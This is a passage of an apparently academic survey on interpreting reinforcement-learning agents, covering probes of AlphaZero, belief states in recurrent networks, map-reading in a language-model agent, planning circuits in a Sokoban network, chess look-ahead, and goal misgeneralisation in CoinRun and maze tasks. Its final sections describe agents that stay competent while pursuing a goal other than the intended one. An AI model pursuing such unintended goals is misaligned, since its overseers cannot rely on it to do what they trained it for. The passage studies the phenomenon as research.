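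A probe that beats its controls shows that the activations carry the information or something correlated with it, such as the agent's direction of travel. It doesn't show that the policy uses the information. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the network may store the information in a form or layer that the researcher did not test.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues applied this method to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network estimates the likely result from a position and suggests moves, which a search procedure then explores. The researchers studied only the network. They took their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes on about 100,000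 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in its training. A penalty kept most of each probe's weights at zero, so it could use only a small part of its layer's 16,384 activations. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board instead of the activations, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe at the tenth layer accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes got better at detecting the opponent's checkmate threats with each layer. Information about material (the pieces each side has) peaked in the early layers and then became harder to read, so a researcher who looked only at the last layer would have missed it.

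McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was least accurate. In all 12 of these positions that the probe rated too favourably for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish accounts for such captures through its search, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them immediately.

They caution that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that accompanies it, and that chess concepts are hard to separate by changing the board. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. They suggest changing the network's activations instead, but warn that this could push it into states it never normally enters. Probing also finds only concepts that someone has labelled. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for unlabelled concepts in AlphaZero.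 Four leading grandmasters then studied those concepts through chess puzzles.

### The belief state of a partially observed task

In chess, both players see the whole board. When observations leave something out, there is a precise standard for what an agent ought to believe. The Bayesian belief state is the probability of each possible state of the environment, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

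b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in s′, and the sum runs over all the old states. Dividing by N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A standard example is the Tiger task, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the treasure, and −1 for listening, which gives an unreliable clue about where the tiger is. Suppose the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 before each clue, and clues are right 80 per cent of the time. The agent believes with probability 0.8 that the tiger is on the left, then listens and hears it on the left.

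The probability of "left" after the tiger's possible move, but before the clue, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Multiplying the probability of each position by the probability of the clue given that position yields 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 for left and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 for right. The new belief in "left" is therefore 0.592 / 0.644 = 0.92. Opening the right-hand door would have lost 12 on average at the old belief, but gains about 1 at the new one.

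The researcher calculates this belief state from the task's rules and the agent's history, so even an agent with no memory has one in this sense. The best achievable Q-values provably depend on the history only through the belief state. Learning accurate Q-values may therefore lead a recurrent network to track it.

### Belief states in recurrent agents

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether the hidden states of recurrent networks contain information about the belief state. In one task, the agent walks down a corridor of 50 squares to a junction, where a treasure lies up or down, and only the first observation shows which. They trained a network to estimate the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief state, measured in bits, instead of using an ordinary probe. The maximum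 possible in this task was 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5, and no agent with less than 5 earned the maximum return. Across agents and stages of training, the correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82.

Most of those bits, however, describe the agent's position, which accounts for 5.67 of them, while the treasure's side accounts for only 1. A total above 5 bits could therefore come from an agent that had forgotten the side. Lambrechts and colleagues also added randomly drifting quantities that had no bearing on the reward. As training went on, the hidden states carried less information about these quantities and more about the relevant ones. This result is more informative, because a network that simply recorded everything would not show this pattern.

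Probing studies need untrained networks as a control. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict reward in a task that other researchers had used with mice. A drop of liquid followed a smell by one to three seconds, except on 10 per cent of trials, when no liquid came. Linear probes recovered 67 per cent of the variation in the belief state from the trained networks. They also recovered 41 per cent from the same networks before training, because even random connections preserve traces of recent inputs that a probe can combine.

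The networks also did not need the belief state to do well. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately in this task, though their activations matched the 25-part belief state much less closely. Hennig and colleagues found that the way activations changed over time was a better sign of training. In the trained networks, the effect of a smell lasted longer than the effect of a reward, as it does in the belief state. The untrained networks did not reliably show this difference.

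Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, explain why decoding the correct belief from a network's activations is too weak a test. In a Tiger task where the tiger stays put, hearing it once on each side leaves the belief at 0.5, whichever side comes first. A network that stored the sequence of clues would have different activations for the two orders. A flexible enough probe could decode the correct belief from either set of activations, but no map could recover the activations from the belief, since both orders give the same belief. Kuo and colleagues therefore fitted maps in both directions and checked that the translated states led to equally good actions.

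Ordinary recurrent agents often earned near-optimal returns even though, by this stricter test, they had nothing equivalent to the belief state. Agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward came much closer to having an equivalent. They also coped better with change. When agents trained on a moving tiger with 70 per cent reliable clues were given 80 per cent reliable clues, those that had learned to predict lost 16 points on average, while the ordinary agents lost 26.

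Similar probes work on language models that read text shaped by a hidden variable. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a linear probe identified which of eight hidden states was active with 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer of the same text. A control model also did better than chance, but its activations did not match the ideal observer's probabilities, so identifying the most likely state is an easier test than recovering the probabilities of all eight.

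### A hidden rule and a sparse autoencoder

An agent's beliefs should also change when its evidence changes. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* describes an agent that sorts shapes into buckets under one of two rules and is told only whether the game accepts each move.

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
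| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules never agree, so the result of a single move takes the correct belief from 0.5 to certainty. The agent's weights were fixed during the tests, but its input included up to eight previous moves and their results. The agent typically began with a move that fit rule 2 and switched to rule 1 if the game rejected it.

To see what changed inside, the researchers used the sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier. Its input is a list h of the agent's 256 activations at a decision, any one of which may mix several kinds of information. Its code z is much longer and has no negative entries. Training minimises

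‖ĥ − h‖² + β Σ zⱼ + α ‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction of h from the code. The second term penalises activity in the code, so most entries stay at zero for any given input and each is more likely to have a simple description. The third term is particular to this study. It rewards codes from which a linear layer can also predict the agent's scores for each action, with ℓ as the true scores and ℓ̂ as the predicted ones. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labels, and people look for the meaning of its entries afterwards.

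Some entries were active mainly when the agent chose a particular shape or bucket. For each bucket, one group contained the entries for which the agent had chosen that bucket at least 80 per cent of the time when the entry was active. At least one entry in the group was active in every decision that involved the bucket. The groups were less precise than their individual entries because the entries' errors occurred in different decisions. When at least one entry in a group was active, the agent had chosen the matching bucket only 51 per cent of the time. In one game, the agent put a triangle in bucket 2, and the entries for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were active. After the rejection, it put the triangle in bucket 3, and the entry for "bucket 3" was active instead of the one for "bucket 2".

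This is good evidence that feedback changed the agent's choice, but poor evidence that the agent has a belief about the rule, because the entries describe the move and the third term in the training objective favours information about moves. An entry for the rule would be active both when circles go to bucket 0 and when triangles go to bucket 3. A stronger test would be to look for such an entry before the agent has picked a shape, then change it and see whether the agent sorts every shape by the other rule.

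### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues, whose tests with keys and doors were described earlier, also probed their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable language model from OpenAI. They did not train it for the task. They described the whole grid to it in text, with one token for each square, and prompted it to reason and then choose a move towards the goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes without loops.

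The probe received activations from three tokens at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of one square. It labelled the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. Arghal and colleagues ran the probe on every square to produce what they call a cognitive map. A nonlinear probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly overall. On 11 × 11 grids it labelled 75.7 per cent correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The maps usually marked the true squares of the agent and the goal, but they also marked several neighbouring squares and missed many walls. On average, the squares rated most likely to hold the agent and the goal were less than two squares from the true ones, even on the largest grids.

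Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. Their result doesn't show this, because their linear probe had the same limitation as the one that had to match a coin to a square number. For any one set of activations, a linear probe with five labels can divide the grid into at most five straight-edged regions, so it could not reproduce scattered walls however simply the model stored them. A linear probe did almost as well as a nonlinear one at predicting the distance to the goal, which requires no coordinates, with average errors of 3.4 and 3.2 steps respectively. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test of how the model encodes the grid.

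They also tried to read the model's plans, as other researchers have done with networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A decoder predicted the next ten moves at once, so that it could not continue from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning, and got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1 per cent of the time. But routes often run straight for several squares, so a decoder that guessed one direction and repeated it would also beat random guessing.

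When the probes used activations from after the model's reasoning instead of before it, their accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5 per cent, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's representations shift from the layout of the grid to the choice of the next move.

### Do the agent's mistakes fit the map?

If the map shows what the model believes, it should help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

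A randomly placed goal would also explain some mistakes. Suppose the agent steps left on an open floor when the real goal is to its right, and a false goal is placed in a random column. Of the six possible left-to-right orders of the agent and the two goals, three have the real goal to the agent's right. In one of those three, the false goal is to the agent's left, so the step would be correct for the false goal. A random goal therefore explains about a third of wrong steps. The same reasoning applies to a straight passage in a maze. The average of 57.9 per cent is well above a third, but in mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes, the figure was 37.4 per cent.

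Even a random goal is too weak a baseline, because the map's errors are systematic and tend to be missing walls. If the model heads straight for the goal and into a dead end, the move is wrong on the real grid but right on any map that omits the blocking wall. The map would then seem to explain the mistake even if the model had represented the wall but did not act on it. A better baseline would add errors of the same kind and number to the real grid at random, and count how many mistakes those altered grids explained.

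If the decoded map accurately recorded what the model acted on, it should have predicted the model's moves, including those that were right on the real grid, better than the real grid did. Across grid sizes, however, 87 per cent of the moves were right on the real grid and only 82.5 per cent were right on the map. On 7 × 7 grids, the published rates imply that about 86 moves in every 1,000 were right only on the real grid and 13 were right only on the map. On 15 × 15 grids, the numbers were nearly equal, at 131 and 128.

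Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to reducing a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed for 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because more candidate goals make more moves acceptable.

Some mistakes may have little to do with the map. When two routes were equally short, the model's attraction to a useless key reduced its success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The map probes had no label for keys, so they can't show whether the model misread the grid in those runs or read it correctly and went for the key anyway.

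### Readable information that edits cannot steer

To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues ran it on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They then copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probes had worked. Copying every layer at once always changed it. But copying every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is close to giving the model the other grid, so this result is only weak evidence of where the model keeps the information it acts on. Probes can read the map before reasoning begins, but there is no evidence yet that the model uses the map at that stage.

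Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed this up with the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They tested their probes only on situations that the probes had not been trained on. The probe placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent of the time after it. Yet the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better after reasoning. The expected value that the model gave up by not taking the best move according to those beliefs fell from 0.47 to 0.27 over all decisions.

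Part of that fall may be an artefact. When a belief spreads over many squares, the expected values of the four moves become more alike, so choosing a worse move loses less expected value. The values also came from inverse reinforcement learning fitted to the model's own moves, and before reasoning they correctly predicted only 29 per cent of new moves, barely better than guessing. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway, which supports the same point with fewer assumptions.

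Okcu and colleagues also tried to steer the model by editing activations near the end of its reasoning, where a probe could read how settled its choice was. Pushing the activations towards a target move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a push of equal size in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at best. Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. When the researchers combined one grid with reasoning written for another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had led to, and at most 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the grid shown. The model can draw on its earlier reasoning at every step, which may be why editing a few later activations had so little effect.

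## Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers could use probes to recover the layout of a grid from GPT-OSS-20B, but editing its activations rarely produced the moves they intended. The same methods have worked much better on a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Researchers can also use probes to predict pushes that this network will make dozens of moves later, which suggests that it has a plan.

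### The game and the network

In the version that researchers use, the agent has to get four boxes onto four target squares in an eight-by-eight area. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The agent can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. If it pushes a box into a corner that isn't a target, it can no longer finish the level. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can also be a mistake, because that box may then block the others.

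The agent sees the whole board, so it doesn't need to remember where things are, but it may need a lot of computation to work out which push is safe. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The version in most of these studies has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each. Before every move, it runs the three layers in order three times, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. Researchers call each round a tick. The hidden state carries over from one move to the next, and each channel is a grid with one cell for each square of the board.

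This network learns through actor-critic training, without being given a model of the game. Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels when it ran for a few steps on the first observation before moving, and they took this as a sign of planning. But extra computation might also help a network that has no plans, for instance by giving information time to spread from one part of the board to another.

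### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for evidence of planning inside the network. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions required an explicit model of the environment, which would have ruled out model-free agents.

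To test whether the agent forms plans, researchers trained a DRC and used probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the correct answer came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, so with five possible answers it had just 160 weights.

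These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its information about a square at that square. The comparison with the raw board slightly favours the network, because one square of the raw board shows only what is on it, while the activations there already include information from the surrounding squares. But when Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which would be unlikely if the activations held only a leftover trace of the picture.

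To look for evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the decoded plans matched the agent's later moves increasingly well. In some levels, the plan first followed a direct but impossible route, then switched to a longer one that worked. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

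The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is the weakest part of the case. The decoded routes increasingly match what the agent will do, but this could happen without the agent comparing alternatives. The abandoned routes are better evidence, but they are selected examples.

The evidence that plans influence action comes from editing the network's activations. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding them to the activations at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of a similar size.

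| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits meant to change the agent's route had results that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the final layer, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent take the long one. Edits that used the probes' weights worked much more reliably. They marked only the first step of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. In the published examples, the decoded arrows also moved to the long route, as expected if the edit had changed a plan and not just a single move.

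During the first 50 million training steps, versions of the network with more readable plans also solved more additional levels when given extra time to compute, which is an expected benefit of planning.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the trained network and asked whether it plans, without giving them the answers. Chung also co-authored the original paper with Bush. On average, the teams' reports contained 8.33 of that paper's 11 findings. The teams did better with probes than with edits, and they missed that the network searches from both ends. Their results only modestly support the original findings, because the agents' language models may have been trained on the paper.

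### Fifty steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC and tested it on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

They also used a more precise edit. If h is the list of activations at a square and p is the probe's weights for the desired direction, the new activations are

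h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This raises the probe's score for that direction, h·p, to a chosen level α if it is below α. With α at 30, for example, a score of 12 goes up by 18, and a score of 35 stays the same. The edit also sets the scores for the other answers to zero.

On hard levels, these edits redirected a box in 49.3 per cent of attempts, or 82.5 per cent when success in any of the three alternative directions counted, as long as the push didn't immediately trap the box. Edits to the agent's own route worked much less often, at 7.1 and 20.7 per cent respectively. Bush and colleagues' near-perfect result for agent routes therefore depended partly on their handmade levels, which always had a second route that worked. Most alternatives on a hard level are bad, and when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

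The network sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. This behaviour makes sense if the network's plans take time to form. A four-step loop loses 0.4 in reward, so it increases the expected total if it raises the chance of earning the 10-point bonus for finishing by more than 4 percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training favours it because it gives the network more time to compute.

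The researchers recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, and most of these loops began in the first five steps. Letting the network compute for six steps before it moved removed about three-quarters of the early loops. The decoded plans were worse than usual when a loop began, and they grew by 2.03 squares per step during loops, compared with 1.37 at matching times when the agent was not in a loop. When the researchers replaced each loop with an equal number of steps of computation without movement, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

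They also retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The agent stood still more often as this penalty shrank, while the total number of steps spent looping or standing still stayed about the same. This is good evidence that most of the loops are useful because they allow more computation. A few may be accidental, since some loops didn't improve the plan more than usual.

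Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more strictly than planning, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found nothing inside the network that represented the value of each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search.

### The plan in individual channels

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the same network's plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many represent movement in one direction. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. They then tested the labels by editing channels to make the agent take a different action.

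| What the channels represent | Number of channels | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Path of a box | 20 | 86.3% |
| Path of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| Paths in several directions | 29 | not reported |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, repeated across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not reported |
| No label | 21 | not reported |

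The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The next-move channels have the highest scores, but these are the weakest evidence of planning because the network computes its action directly from those channels. The scores for the box channels are stronger evidence, since the plan has to pass through several more stages before it affects a move.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier probes found a representation that was predictive but not causal, because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The results for the agent's path fit this explanation, since editing channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time and editing with probes worked 20.7 per cent of the time. For boxes, the difference between 86.3 and 82.5 per cent is within the margins of error.

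To find out which channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers set a group's stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels. This cut the share by 41.3 per cent, so the path channels matter more even when the groups are the same size.

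The 21 unlabelled channels are among the 37 that mattered less. The researchers describe them as not very useful, but this test removes only what a channel has stored and leaves intact what it computes afresh from the picture. More than a fifth of the network's channels therefore remain unexplained.

Short-term path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones represent moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

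### Building a path on a small board

A corner of a board is enough to follow the algorithm that Taufeeque and colleagues describe. Letters mark open squares, # marks a wall, the box is on A and the target is T:

```
A  B  #
C  #  #
D  E  T
```

There is also a wall below the bottom row, and the agent has room to get behind the box. The agent can get the box to the target by pushing it down twice and then right twice. Pushing it right from A gets it only to B, where walls block the way right and down.

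| Stage | Pushes with positive activation |
|---|---|
| Start | right from A, down from A, right from E |
| Extend | also right from B, down from C, right from D |
| Prune | right from B disappears, right from A weakens |
| Choose | down from A, down from C, right from D, right from E |

At the start, filters that respond to the picture activate the path channels next to boxes and targets. The box on A activates "right" and "down" there, and the target activates "right" on E, since pushing a box right from E would move it onto the target.

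Other filters extend these beginnings. In the "down" channel, a forward filter passes activation from each square to the one below, so "down from C" is activated by "down from A". A turning filter passes activation to another direction's channel, so "down from C" activates "right from D". Backward filters pass activation back along the path, so "right from E" also activates "right from D", where the two halves of the path meet. Turning filters are weaker than straight ones, so the network continues in a straight line where it can.

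Walls and targets stop a path by adding negative activation. The wall below D keeps the "down" path from continuing, and the wall beside B puts a negative value at the end of the path to the right. The filters that extend paths also carry negative values, so this negative value travels back from the wall to B and then to A. This lets the network abandon a path that it has already partly extended.

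Finally, short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. "Down from A" has support from a complete path, while "right from A" has been losing support, so "down" suppresses "right". In the real network, all these stages overlap and repeat at every tick. Other channels copy the chosen pushes into a path for the agent, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box, and select its next move.

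Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In one level, they made the activation at a wall positive, and the network planned a path through it. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the path from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

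The explanation also helped the researchers fix a failure. The original network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares, because activation faded as paths grew longer. Strengthening the filters that maintain and extend paths by a factor of 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. This doesn't make the algorithm work on boards of every size, because a stronger boost could make the activations chaotic.

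### Other networks that play Sokoban

Two networks trained in the same way can differ inside, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRCs trained from different random weights. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and filters that extend paths, and most showed the expected pattern of suppression between directions. They found these channels with an automatic method. On the original network, this method agreed only moderately with their hand labels, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent (F1 accounts for both missed channels and false finds). The replication therefore supports the general design more than the details, and they did not repeat every causal test.

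Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, changed the design so that their recurrent networks run through their layers only once per move. They applied Bush and colleagues' probes to a two-layer network and a four-layer network. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two played almost equally well. This suggests that a shallow network can spread its planning over several moves, though the probes measured only how much of the plan was readable.

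Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man game. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Intentions, a partial model and the question of a goal

The path channels are closer to intentions than to beliefs. A belief about a coin's location is correct if the coin is there. A path channel represents pushes that the agent has not made yet, and it usually turns out correct because the network acts on it. Within this network, the edits justify saying that the agent pushed the box down because it planned to.

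The network has also learned part of a transition model, a model of how actions change the board. The filter for "right" passes activation one square to the right, where a push to the right would move a box, and walls cancel pushes that the rules forbid. A researcher who relied on the label "model-free" would have missed this. But the learned model is a model of paths, and nobody has shown that the network predicts complete future boards.

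Both results depend on an unusually helpful architecture. Each channel is already a map of the board, and the filters move information one square at a time, just as pieces move in Sokoban. A network without that layout might plan differently, or its plans might be much harder to find. Even with this architecture, Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

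They still describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They also compare the path activations to a value function, because targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the network selects the path with the stronger activation. That would supply some of the evaluation missing from their 2024 paper.

One of their tests shows the limits of this comparison. They gave the network two partly built paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer path, though every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter path had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short paths because they connect first, so the activations don't measure the return each path would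 bring.

The findings also don't show that the network has a separate, general representation of its goal. Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, but the network could record those positions without representing a goal of filling them. The targets' pink colour starts a path, and in training that colour always marked the squares where boxes earned reward. The findings therefore fit "get the boxes onto the targets" and "connect boxes to pink squares" equally well. To show a separate goal, researchers would need to find an internal state they could change to make the same machinery build paths to something else, such as the corners of the board.

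### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a larger network, the policy network of the leading chess program Leela Chess Zero. They studied it without the search procedure that normally runs alongside it. The network is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), and its layout also follows the board, with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

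They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In each, they looked for signs of the player's second move, which they call the third move because they count the opponent's reply as the second. They replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the third move's destination square reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square was less than a third as big on a logarithmic scale.

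They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A probe could identify the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when the probe was used on an untrained network. This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in such puzzles. But they chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely and followed only the best line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines.

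*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were faint by then and varied greatly with the type of position. In puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other. The network therefore seems to consider more than one line, but neither study describes its algorithm in as much detail as is available for Sokoban.

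Look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the chess network would make if its later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Using Jenner and colleagues' tests, they still found look-ahead along the winning line in these puzzles. The correct move was usually a sacrifice or another forcing move, and the network often replaced it with a quieter one.

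The later layers increasingly favoured safe play, so Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. When they ran the search procedure that generates the network's training targets, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move, so the error did not come from the training objective. They have not identified the mechanism behind the preference for safety. Someone who had found the look-ahead and assumed it controlled the output would have predicted the wrong move in these positions.

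## Which goal the agent learned: changed environments and edited networks

When an agent's behaviour in training fits two goals equally well, as it did with targets and pink squares in Sokoban, researchers can build levels in which the two goals require different moves. Langosco and colleagues did this with several video games to look for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

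### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun agents trained on levels where the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end generally ran past the coin when it was somewhere else. They still got past the enemies and obstacles on the way.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. The coin must therefore have influenced them, though weakly. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and a larger share made them more likely still.

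"Move right" and "go to the end wall" also led to the same behavior in training, so the researchers tested the agent with an end wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. The critic's estimate, which barely responded to the coin, was highest just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall. The two could differ because the trained actor doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose actions, and the critic had never been trained on pictures from beyond the wall. Still, someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

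This agent may not have a goal at all, since it never reaches a place and stays there. "Tends to go right, getting past whatever is in the way" describes its behaviour about as well as "wants to be further right".

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test levels the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests.

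### How often the goals have to come apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few unusual levels may not always be enough, as they were in CoinRun. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and two goals call for different behaviour in 2 per cent of training levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal is still optimal in the other 98 per cent, so its average return is at most 0.02 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible return, it can stop at this policy. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which policies the network and the training method make likely.

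One experiment used a simulated mouse in small grid mazes. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. This stopped once about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a version of the keys and chests game. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in only 1 per cent of levels was enough.

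Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and a regret of nearly 1 when it is somewhere else. A program that keeps selecting high-regret levels will therefore show the mouse more and more levels with the cheese outside the corner, even if nobody has guessed the mouse's wrong goal. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

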